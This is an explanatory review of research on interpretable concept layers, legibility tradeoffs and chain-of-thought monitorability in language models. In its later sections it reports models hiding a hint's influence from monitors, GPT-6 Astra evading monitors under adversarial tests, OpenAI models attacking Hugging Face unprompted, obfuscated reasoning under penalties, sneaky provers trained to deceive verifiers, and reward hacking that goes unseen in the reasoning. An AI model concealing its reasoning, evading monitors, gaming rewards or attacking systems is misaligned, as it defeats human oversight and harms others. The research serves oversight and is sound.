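Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens and writes in blocks of 64 tokens. Like other transformers, it ends with a list of numbers for each token, the hidden state, from which an output layer scores every possible token. Madsen and colleagues split this list into three parts:

hidden state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

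Each named concept has its own direction, and the model adds up the directions of the active concepts according to their strengths. About 101,000 unnamed concepts work the same way, but the model learns them without labels. The residual is whatever remains after subtracting the other two parts. (It isn't the residual stream.)

The labels apply to whole chunks, so the concept loss measures only how well the model predicts whether a concept appears somewhere in the chunk. If the model gives a concept probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 at three hidden tokens, the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 72%, and the loss compares this with the label. Two more losses train the unnamed concepts to reconstruct what the named concepts leave out, without duplicating the named concepts.

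People have to interpret the unnamed concepts afterwards, as they do with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) labelled them from the tokens each one promotes. Some had clear themes, such as British spelling or broken Unicode characters. On a measure of coherence calculated from the model, the unnamed concepts typically scored 0.20 to 0.30, while named concepts scored 0.35 to 0.45.

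The residual largely determines what we can learn from Steerling-8B about how much legibility limits learning. Because the residual contains everything the concepts miss, the three parts always add up exactly to the original hidden state, and would do so even if the concept strengths were random numbers. In normal use, the output layer therefore receives exactly what it would receive in a model with no concept layer.

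Training still pushes Steerling-8B to be legible, because the concept loss shapes the network and the team randomly suppressed the residual so that the model would rely on it less. But its predictions don't have to depend on concepts alone. Barbiero and colleagues, who call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "an artefact of model design", set a stricter condition, which is that fixing the concepts should also fix the output. Steerling-8B doesn't meet this condition, since two hidden states with the same concepts can have different residuals.

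### Scaling at equal compute

Madsen and colleagues tested how the concept layer affects loss by training next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the layer. For each of these four families, they trained four to six model sizes at each of four compute budgets, giving smaller models more text to keep total compute about the same. They then estimated the lowest loss achievable at each budget.

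They then fitted a power law, in which loss is proportional to compute raised to a small negative exponent.

| Family | Exponent | Fall in loss from 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token, ordinary | −0.060 | 13% |
| Next-token, with concepts | −0.070 | 15% |
| Diffusion, ordinary | −0.053 | 11% |
| Diffusion, with concepts | −0.072 | 15% |

The team describes the result as a small, fixed offset in the exponents and concludes that the penalty doesn't grow with scale. It shows no sign of growing in this range. But a fixed offset in an exponent has a growing effect on loss as compute increases. Taken literally, these exponents mean that models with concepts would eventually overtake ordinary ones.

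Madsen and colleagues have a more plausible explanation. The concept list is the same size in every model, so it takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest one and only 4% in Steerling-8B. The smallest concept models do unusually badly, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper. The sweeps therefore show that the concept models' disadvantage shrinks as models grow, but not how much of it would remain in a large model.

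The fitted limits on loss for unlimited parameters and data have the same problem. For next-token models, the limit is 1.86 without concepts and 1.19 with them. But the concept layer can't lower the best achievable loss, because the residual lets both kinds of model represent the same predictions. The range for the 1.19 figure is also wide, from 0.49 to 1.59.

The evidence covers a narrower range of compute than the paper's "three orders of magnitude" suggests. The largest compute budget was 17 times the smallest for ordinary models and 31 times the smallest for models with concepts. Training Steerling-8B took about 250 times the largest of these budgets, but the team did not train an ordinary model of that size on the same data. They used the small models to predict a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and its actual loss was 2.72. The prediction was fairly close, but it doesn't show what loss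 an ordinary model would have reached.

The overhead also stays small only if the list of concepts doesn't grow. The concept layer stores two sets of 4,096 numbers for each named concept, one to detect it and one to represent it. For 33,732 concepts, that is about 280 million parameters. The team hopes to reach millions of concepts, and a single million would take about 8.2 billion parameters, as many as the whole model has now.

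An earlier report from the company, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), describes the loss in performance from legibility more plainly. It compared models with and without concepts at three sizes and found nearly parallel scaling lines, with the concept models slightly behind. The report calls this small gap "a fixed tax".

### Benchmarks against models with more compute

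Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Average of seven benchmarks | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
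| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |

The other six models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about six points, or 11%, lower. It scores higher than the two weakest models and well below the strongest. The gap was wider after further training to follow instructions, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 on a different set of six benchmarks and five similar models averaged 45.4.

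These results show that a model with a concept layer can be useful. They can't show how much the layer lowers performance, because the models also differ in their data and training methods. Such differences can easily change scores by more than the gap in the table. For example, Steerling-8B's first round of training hid too many tokens and included little mathematics or code. A second, much shorter round corrected both problems and raised its MMLU score by 17 points and its GSM8K score by 30. Measuring how much of the remaining gap comes from the concepts would require an ordinary model with matched data and training methods.

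### How much of a prediction goes through the concepts

The output layer is linear, so each token's score is the sum of contributions from the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the residual. Madsen and colleagues add the absolute values of these contributions and calculate the share that comes from named and unnamed concepts together. It was 87.6% after the second round of training and 89.3% after instruction training.

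These figures combine named and unnamed concepts, so they don't show how much comes from concepts that people defined. Ignoring the signs of the contributions can also be misleading. Suppose the named concepts add 3 to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 3, and the residual adds 1. Concepts would get 6/7, or 86%, of the credit, even though they cancel out and the entire score comes from the residual.

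Removing a part is a better test, and the two published results for the residual seem to conflict. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) removed the residual from the finished model and found "only a small effect" on several benchmarks. But when Madsen and colleagues trained a model with about 1.5 billion parameters without any residual, its loss was clearly higher throughout training. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the right ending for a passage, it scored about 31%, compared with 36% for the same model with a residual. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its lead over chance.

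The results are compatible. Steerling-8B had learned with the residual available most of the time, and random suppression of the residual had prepared it to work without one. The smaller model had to learn everything through the concepts. Its unnamed concepts were also restricted, because the team saved parameters by building all of them from 256 underlying directions in a hidden state with 2,304 dimensions. In a separate test that kept the residual, giving each unnamed concept an unrestricted direction raised the concepts' share from about 80% to 90% without changing performance. The restriction may therefore explain some of the loss on HellaSwag, and a model with less restricted unnamed concepts might do better without a residual.

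None of these tests removes the unnamed concepts too, so nobody knows how well the named ones would predict alone. The design suggests they would predict badly if they carried only the information in their labels. Each label applies to a whole chunk of about 110 tokens on average, so the correct named concepts are the same for every token in it. Knowing that a passage is about election law isn't enough to tell whether the next word is "the" or "court". The model's own concept strengths do vary from token to token. Some of this variation may reflect where a concept occurs, and some may be leakage.

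Madsen and colleagues' measures of legibility don't show whether a concept carries only the information its name describes. One rates how well the tokens that a concept promotes fit its name. The score was 3.77 out of 5, but a concept with a fitting name can still carry other information. Another detects only linear overlap between named and unnamed concepts. A third, the concept loss, is about 0.002, mostly because each concept is rare. In one test, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts to each chunk. A detector that ignored the text and gave every concept the same 8-in-33,732 chance would have a loss of about 0.0023. Guide Labs gives stronger evidence that detection works. Its model ranked examples where a concept was present above examples where it was absent 96.2% of the time.

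One experiment helped keep the concepts' meanings intact without measurably hurting performance. During training, the team sometimes replaced the model's named concepts with the correct ones, much as in Koh and colleagues' separate training. When they kept doing this half the time, the match between concepts and their names reached about 3.7 out of 5. When they phased it out early, the match stalled near 2.6. Loss and benchmark scores were about the same either way. So two models can perform equally well even when one's concepts fit their names much better, and training can favor the more legible model.

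In *Steerling-8B*, an online discussion of the model, a commenter worried that it might look interpretable even if the concepts credited for its decisions don't cause them. The concepts directly affect the output, because the model adds them to every token's score. Whether they control what the model writes is less certain. Madsen and colleagues tested this by adding a concept's direction to the network's internal activations as it generated text. After the first round of training, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, no matter how strongly the direction was added. They attribute this to the fact that training had never included such changes, so they added a short phase that taught the model to respond to them.

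The second round of training improved steering, but the controls remained imperfect. An AI judge rated the text from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept and for its quality, and the team combined the two ratings. Steering scored 1.02 before the second round and 1.15 after it. Describing the concept in the prompt instead scored 1.16 before that round, mainly because the text was better written.

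## Does readable step-by-step reasoning cost accuracy or computation?

Language models are usually more capable when they write out their reasoning, though the steps can help even if people can't read them. In the best-known experiment, a model trained to write solutions that people can check quickly was about 20 percentage points less accurate on school mathematics than one trained only to answer correctly. Having a second model rewrite the finished solutions seems to avoid this loss, but it takes more computation, and the rewritten solution may not show how the first model got its answer. The newest models can also solve many problems without writing any steps, so there is less reasoning to read.

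### Why writing steps adds power

A concept bottleneck restricts the information that later layers receive, whereas a chain of thought lets the model do more computation. A transformer has only a fixed number of layers to compute each token. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad, where the model writes down the result of one part of a problem and reads it back as input for the next. The length of the text, rather than the number of layers, then limits how many steps the model can do in sequence.

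Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and a model has to give their order after a list of swaps.

| Swap these places | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
| 2 and 4 | C D B E A |

A model that writes down the order after each swap needs only the previous line and the next swap to produce the next line, so the same small computation works for any number of swaps. A model that must answer at once has to combine all the swaps within its layers. It can save time by working in parallel, combining the first swap with the second and the third with the fourth, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. A list of 1,000 swaps takes about 10 rounds, and a list of a million takes 20. But the network has the same number of layers however long the list is, so this method fails when the list is long enough.

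Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much power written steps add.

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve |
| In proportion to log n | Slightly more |
| In proportion to n | Also every yes-or-no task that needs one pass through the input and a fixed number of memory states |
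| Polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Tracking the cups is a task of the type in the third row, because five cups have only 120 possible orders to remember. Without written steps, no transformer of fixed size can track them through lists of every length, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. But a deep enough network can do it for lists up to any given length. A model that has to answer without writing steps can therefore often still do the task if it has more layers. The last two rows assume a slightly modified transformer, and all the results concern whether suitable weights exist, not whether training will find them.

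The argument holds even if the steps aren't readable. A model could number the 120 orders and write its steps as "17, 84, 3", as long as it could read its own code. Readable steps mainly take more text. "After the third swap, the order is C, E, B, D, A" uses more than ten tokens, while that order's number might use only one.

Some tokens can improve accuracy even though they contain no intermediate results. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without a chain of thought (CoT). Appending the numbers from 1 to 500 to each competition mathematics problem raised the model's accuracy from 77% to about 89%. The numbers are unrelated to the problems, so they probably help by giving the network more positions at which to compute in parallel. The effect was smaller or unclear on most other tests, and on one test of strategic scheming, appending ten numbers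 lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points.

### The legibility tax

When a model writes its reasoning both for itself and for a reader, the two purposes can conflict. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI studied this conflict with grade-school math problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible.

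Their alternative trains a large model, called the prover, against a much smaller one, called the verifier. In the main experiment, the verifier was a thousandth of the prover's size. Training goes through several rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for right solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for convincing wrong ones.
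3. The prover's new solutions become examples for the next verifier, which learns to catch the latest tricks.

To test legibility, the researchers gave people 45 seconds to judge whether each whole solution, not just its final answer, was correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracy of the two trained models at about 80% and 60%.

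| Model | Accuracy | How well people could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Lowest | Well |
| Trained only for right answers | About 80% | Worse as training went on |
| Trained against the verifier | About 60% | As well as the starting model |

Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy gap between the two trained models a legibility tax. Training against the verifier made the model substantially more accurate than it was at the start, and it stayed equally legible. It was still less accurate than the model trained without having to be legible.

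The 20-point gap may overstate the trade-off between accuracy and readability. The researchers could have stopped the accuracy-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but its solutions were easier to check, though they knew of no principled way to choose when. The 45-second limit also penalizes long solutions, even clear ones. And the experiment used only one set of fairly easy problems.

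The gap also depends on the verifier's size. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard for people to check. When the verifier was 10,000 times smaller, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were also hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, and that a very small verifier can't follow the solutions at all.

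In this experiment, a solution is legible if a reader can tell whether it is right. Kirchner and colleagues treat explaining how the model found the answer as a separate goal.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to reason without having to be readable and another to turn the result into something readable. Kim and Lee tried this with small open models. They trained a solver only to get the right answer, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a verifier. The translator had to keep the solver's final answer.

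| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6 |
| Solver | 57.0 |
| Solver with translator | 56.9 |
| One model trained against a verifier | 22.3 |

The translator gave the same answer as the solver 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. The comparison with the last row is less informative because that model had to write its checkable solution without working on the problem first, which Kim and Lee say could have been another main cause of its low score. The translations generally became shorter and more structured during training, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found them easier to check.

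Translation avoids a loss of accuracy but adds computation. The solver and the translator could each write up to 2,048 tokens per problem, so the method can roughly double the text generated. A user who only needs the answer can skip the translation.

A valid translation shows that the answer is right, but not how the solver reached it. If a prompt contains a leaked answer and the solver copies it, the translator could still write a sound derivation that ends in the same number. A teacher could use that derivation to check the mathematics, but it wouldn't reveal the copying. Kim and Lee would still count the translation as faithful, because they define a faithful translation as one whose final answer matches the solver's.

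Their training discouraged one kind of misleading translation by penalizing the translator for making the solver's wrong answers unusually convincing. But this required knowing the right answers during training. The solver's reasoning is also no easier to follow than before, so anyone who wants to know how it solved the problem still has to read the original text.

### Measuring what a reader can detect

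For many safety purposes, a reader needs to know what a model did, not whether its answer is right. This is what monitorability measures. OpenAI scores it by multiplying two rates:

monitorability = true-positive rate × true-negative rate

Suppose a model relied on a hint in 100 runs and ignored it in another 100. A monitor reads the chains of thought and flags 80 of the first group and 10 of the second. Its true-positive rate is 0.8 and its true-negative rate is 0.9, and the score is their product, 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. A monitor that never flags anything also scores 0, even if the behaviour is so rare that the monitor is nearly always right.

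The score depends on the monitor as well as the model, so comparing models fairly requires using the same monitor. OpenAI's test suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can identify why the model's behaviour changed. Others test whether the monitor can identify which method the model used on a problem with only a few possible methods, or whether the model cheated on a task. In almost every setting, monitors given the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors given only actions and answers.

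### A smaller model that reasons for longer

OpenAI found that models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it out. This suggests using a smaller model and letting it write more to make monitoring easier.

OpenAI tested the idea by training a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100, then training them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. The researchers ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared monitorability between models with the same average pass rate on three benchmarks. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger model's pass rate and be easier to monitor, but it used more computation, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax.

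In an invented example, a large model uses 10 units of computation per token and solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, while a small model uses 1 unit per token but writes 20,000 tokens.

| Model | Tokens | Computation per token | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Small | 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 |

The small model takes twice as much computation and leaves 20 times as much text for a monitor to read. A developer could instead use the extra 10,000 units of computation to let the large model reason for longer. According to OpenAI, the small model would then be slightly less capable than the large one but much easier to monitor. The user might also have to wait longer, which OpenAI's comparison leaves out.

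The result is a trend across a few models, each trained only once. The medium-sized model clearly didn't fit the pattern of the others, possibly by chance. The benchmarks also resembled the training tasks, so smaller models might fall further behind on unfamiliar problems.

Developers can make a model somewhat easier to monitor without changing it. After models had answered, OpenAI asked them follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint they had been given. The monitor improved more when it read the models' reasoning about these questions than when it saw only their replies. Follow-up questions take extra computation only in the cases someone decides to examine.

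### Looped models

Some newer designs do more computation between written tokens. A looped language model runs the same layers several times before it writes a token. Ouro-2.6B, for example, has 48 layers and normally runs them four times, so each token passes through 192 layers in total.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested two Ouro models with four, six and eight loops. In five of the eight tasks, the prompt included the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the hardest tests, the prompt also included an instruction to hide the guess's influence. A monitor then judged whether the chain of thought revealed that the model had relied on the guess.

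Their score differs from OpenAI's. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time without the guess and 80% with it. Then at least half of its correct answers with the guess are due to the guess. If the monitor flags 30% of all the correct answers given with the guess, the score is 0.3/0.5 = 60%. The score is capped at 100% and false alarms don't lower it, so a monitor that flagged everything would score perfectly.

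The table shows the three tasks on which extra loops clearly reduced monitorability for the smaller Ouro model when it was told directly to conceal the guess.

| Task | Monitorability, 4 loops (%) | Monitorability, 8 loops (%) | Right answers, 4 loops (%) | Right answers, 8 loops (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9 | 41.8 | 54.0 | 49.0 |
| Science | 40.8 | 23.6 | 52.4 | 59.3 |
| Engineering | 54.4 | 43.6 | 64.2 | 56.7 |

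Monitorability stayed fairly stable on the other five tasks. Doubling the loops roughly doubles the layers' computation per token, but average accuracy on this test barely changed, rising from 66.7% to 67.2% for the smaller model and from 76.1% to 77.0% for the larger. These percentages don't cleanly measure ability, because many prompts gave the answer away.

The chains of thought didn't become consistently shorter with more loops, so their length doesn't explain the decline. In one logic puzzle, the model referred to the user's guess repeatedly with four loops, used it mainly as a check with six, and didn't mention it with eight. The model may have done more of its reasoning internally, or it may have become better at following the instruction to hide the guess. Ouro's normal setting is four loops, so running it with eight may also have changed its behaviour in ways that wouldn't occur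 in a model designed for eight.

Wang and colleagues also compared another looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. When the models were told to conceal the guess, Nanbeige's average monitorability score was 78.8%, and the others ranged from 66.2% to 79.3%. Without that instruction, it scored higher than all six. The models had different training data and abilities, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looping, but it shows that a looped model can be as easy to monitor as ordinary ones.

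### A model that revises its text

DiffusionGemma, a 2026 model from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model like Steerling-8B. It does its extra computation by starting with a block of 256 random tokens and revising the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions, it passes on the current tokens and a list of numbers for each position. The finished text doesn't show the earlier revisions or these numbers.

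*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) measures opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation that can take place between two readable points. If only the finished text counts as readable, the upper limit for DiffusionGemma is 608,016 steps, 28.6 times the limit for the ordinary Gemma 4 model it is based on. This is a worst case that assumes more revisions than the 12 to 16 the model usually makes.

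The researchers then tested whether the numbers passed between revisions could be made readable. These numbers come from the model's probabilities for each token, so they kept only the information about tokens with a probability above 3%. Performance on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks didn't fall. More than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled the final text at that position or nearby. If these tokens count as readable, the opaque serial depth drops to 23,571 steps, only 1.1 times that of Gemma 4.

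Forcing the model's intermediate state into a mostly readable form didn't reduce its accuracy on these benchmarks, but it created much more to read, since each block can have up to 48 versions. Engels and colleagues warn that the result depends on how DiffusionGemma works. The numbers it passes on are weighted averages of the codes for individual tokens, which keeps them close to words. Other designs, or heavy reinforcement learning, could make these numbers much harder to interpret.

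On OpenAI's evaluations, DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as Gemma 4, even though it wrote shorter chains of thought. This may be partly because its reasoning usually spans several blocks. The model writes the blocks in order, and each can use only the finished text of the earlier ones.

Within a block, some reasoning can be readable in intermediate versions of the text but missing from the final one. The researchers asked DiffusionGemma to continue a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous two, but to write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. In the Fibonacci sequence, for example, 13 would become "1Gold", although the model would still need the 3 to calculate the next number, 21. The model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold".

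### What frontier models can do without writing

GPT-6 Astra is much better than earlier OpenAI models at answering immediately. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, it matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of 37 benchmarks when neither model wrote any steps, and scored 19.5 points higher on average. Accuracy rose from 39% to 77% on competition mathematics and from 1% to 55% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult visual pattern puzzles. But Astra still solved only 31% of sudoku puzzles and 15% of KenKen puzzles, which combine arithmetic with a sudoku-like grid.

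The researchers also estimated Astra's time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. GPT-5.5's was about 3 minutes. Their first estimate for Astra was 150 minutes, which they distrusted because ten of the benchmarks had become too easy to be useful. They then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. They guess that the true figure is 15 to 40 minutes. A commenter objected that Astra might well succeed at some of the longer tasks, and that its success doesn't fall steadily with task length. The puzzle results support the second objection, so no single time horizon describes Astra well.

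In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without chain of thought*, Subramani (2026) tested the number of steps more directly. One question described a city whose airport is named after an inventor and asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Subramani made the question harder by describing the city less and less directly.

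| How the question identified the city | Astra (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, but through Albert Einstein's birth city | 20 | 0 |

Astra could take more unwritten steps than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, but its accuracy still fell as the chain got longer. We would expect this if depth limits how many steps a model can take without writing. Subramani ran each question only 20 or 50 times and chose these examples because they were informative, so the percentages are rough. Subramani thinks Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because many of the questions were newly made up for the test.

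Researchers disagree about what caused the fall in monitorability. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as using looped layers. Subramani suspects that looping helps a lot, because it gives the model several chances to recall facts and passes more information from one loop to the next than a single written token could carry. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, the OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed the fall to greater intelligence, not to changes in architecture.

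OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that were better at predicting text also reasoned better without written steps, and that some architectural changes also helped. If so, keeping the old architecture would slow the move towards unwritten reasoning but not stop it.

Astra is also harder to monitor when it does write. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths, so the drop isn't only due to Astra writing less. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, though this is largely based on tests that told the model to do so. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the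 risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

Losing readable reasoning would make AI incidents harder to investigate. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to, and an expert told Fortune that reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened. OpenAI has said it won't accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit, but Gizmodo notes that it hasn't explained how it would define that limit.

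## Does training the written reasoning also change the computation behind it?

Training can change a model's written reasoning while leaving its behaviour almost the same, or it can change both. Rewarding informative reasoning has so far caused little or no loss of accuracy, though on science and mathematics questions it made the reasoning longer. Few studies have looked inside the models, so researchers mostly don't know whether the internal computation changed too.

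Whether training the written reasoning changes the computation behind it depends largely on how much the answer relies on the text. If the model uses its chain of thought to reach the answer, the text is part of the computation, and changing one changes the other. But a model that has already computed its answer could write almost any explanation without affecting it, so training could improve the explanation without changing how the model reaches the answer.

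### Steps that read well and steps that matter

While solving a geometry problem, a model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This second step uncovered a sign error and raised the model's chance of reaching its final answer from about 52% to 94%. The first step had no effect on that chance, although the two look equally useful.

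The example comes from *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, which measures a step's importance by stopping the solution just before and just after it. From each point, the model finishes the solution 50 times, and the researchers count how often it reaches the original final answer:

importance = chance of that answer after the step − chance before the step

If 26 of 50 attempts made before the step reach the answer, and 47 of 50 made after it do, the step's importance is 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42. The researchers call a step consequential if they are at least 95% confident that it changed the chance of reaching the answer by more than 0.1. In the main test, on math solutions from a 1.7-billion-parameter model, only 1.8% of steps were consequential.

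They then trained other language models to find these steps from the text alone. A perfect ranking of the steps would score 1 and random guessing about 0.02, but noise in the measurements limits even an ideal reader to roughly 0.6.

| | Solutions with wrong answers | Solutions with right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained readers | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Limit set by noise | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |

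The steps that mattered may be easier to identify in wrong solutions partly because the model often makes up its answer at the very end, so a reader can do fairly well by picking the step that states it. An obvious mistake may also be easier to spot than the idea that solved a problem. Larger reader models did little better than small ones, which suggests that the text of a right solution contains little information about which steps mattered.

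However, the model may still need a step whose importance is zero. Suppose a model adding 47 and 38 always correctly writes "7 plus 8 is 15". The chance of a right answer is the same before and after this step, so its importance is zero, but changing the 15 to 16 could still make the answer wrong. The measure picks out steps that could easily have gone differently, and it can miss other steps that the answer depends on.

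The same problem affects another of the study's conclusions. The share of solutions that were likely to succeed from the first step onwards rose from 25% in the smallest model to 39% in one with 8 billion parameters. The researchers take this to mean that the larger model had effectively solved more problems before it began to write. But each of the 50 attempts includes all the remaining reasoning, so a high chance of success at the start shows only that the model solves the problem reliably, perhaps because it writes out the steps.

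*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) offers some evidence that the content of the text matters. It compares shorter and longer solutions that the same model wrote for the same question using the same plan, and concludes that content helps more than length. This may not hold for every model, since strings of meaningless numbers helped GPT-6 Astra on some tests.

### The text can go while the computation stays

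Training can remove written steps without removing the computation they recorded. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies a simple task, multiplying certain inputs that are each +1 or −1. The model first learns to write out intermediate results, multiplying the numbers in pairs, then multiplying those products in pairs, and so on. Training then removes the written steps in stages. With eight relevant numbers there are three stages, since 2³ = 8. The finished model answers directly, computing the intermediate results in its activations instead of writing them out.

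Penalising the content of the reasoning carries a similar risk. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that penalising unwanted thoughts can remove them from the text without stopping the misbehaviour.

Such pressure does not always have a large effect. OpenAI accidentally graded the written reasoning of some models during training, then investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have changed their monitorability much. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside reviewer found the evidence largely reassuring and wrote that it removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

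### What ordinary training does

Most reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer. Some earlier studies found that monitorability still improved early in training. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested how general this is by training two small reasoning models on different mixtures of tasks. They scored monitorability as OpenAI does, from 0 to 1. The table shows the highest score each model reached.

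| Training data | 4 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following only | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Mathematics, code and science | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| All four | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Mathematics, code and science, then instruction following | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Adding instruction-following tasks, which reward a model for obeying stated requirements such as a format, helped both models. The models in the last row had an advantage, though, because they trained for 1,200 steps instead of 800, which gave them more chances to record a high score.

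Most of the improvement came in the first 300 steps. Training on mathematics alone raised the average score by 0.11 over those steps, but the score later fell by 0.04. Monitorability didn't reliably improve with ability, and on some tasks one rose while the other fell. Training the larger model on science made its reasoning slightly less monitorable on science questions.

Xiong and colleagues also looked for internal changes that accompanied higher monitorability scores. The more monitorable models gave less varied responses and attended more to the prompt. Their answers tended to attend less to the reasoning, though more attention would be expected if the answers had come to depend more on it. Most of the tests add a hint to the prompt and check whether the reasoning reveals the hint's influence, so a model can score well by closely following and repeating the prompt. Xiong and colleagues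 warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability".

A second test had more favourable results. The researchers changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed with it. In the larger model, answers followed the altered reasoning more often when monitorability was high. The smaller model showed this pattern clearly in mathematics but less consistently elsewhere. Attention is also an imperfect guide to what a model uses, so it remains unclear whether training made the answers depend more on the reasoning.

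Flawed rewards can make a model's written reasoning stop matching its behaviour, even when training doesn't penalise the reasoning. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but training rewarded answers that exceeded it. Across three such tasks, the models did what the flawed reward favoured in 87% of their answers, compared with 5% for models trained on the intended reward.

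The reasoning was still mostly about the stated task. A model could write about staying within the length limit and then produce an answer three times too long. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the answers that followed the flawed reward.

The text could still affect behaviour. Yan and Hewitt gave the reasoning from the word-limit task to the original model, which had never trained on the flawed reward. It exceeded the limit about as often as it did after reading text that openly stated the aim. The reasoning listed many topics to cover, and covering them took too many words. So a chain of thought can help cause a behaviour without making it easy for a reader to predict.

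To make the reasoning more open, Yan and Hewitt had a language model compare high-reward and low-reward answers and describe what the reward seemed to favour. They then trained the original model again, adding this description to the prompt in half of its attempts. The updates taught the model to write the same reasoning without the description in its prompt.

| | Flawed reward alone | With descriptions |
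|---|---|---|
| Answers that followed the flawed reward | 87% | 79% |
| Share of those answers that the monitor flagged | 18% | 85% |
| Monitorability of the behaviour | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Monitorability of the reward used in training | 0.17 | 0.59 |

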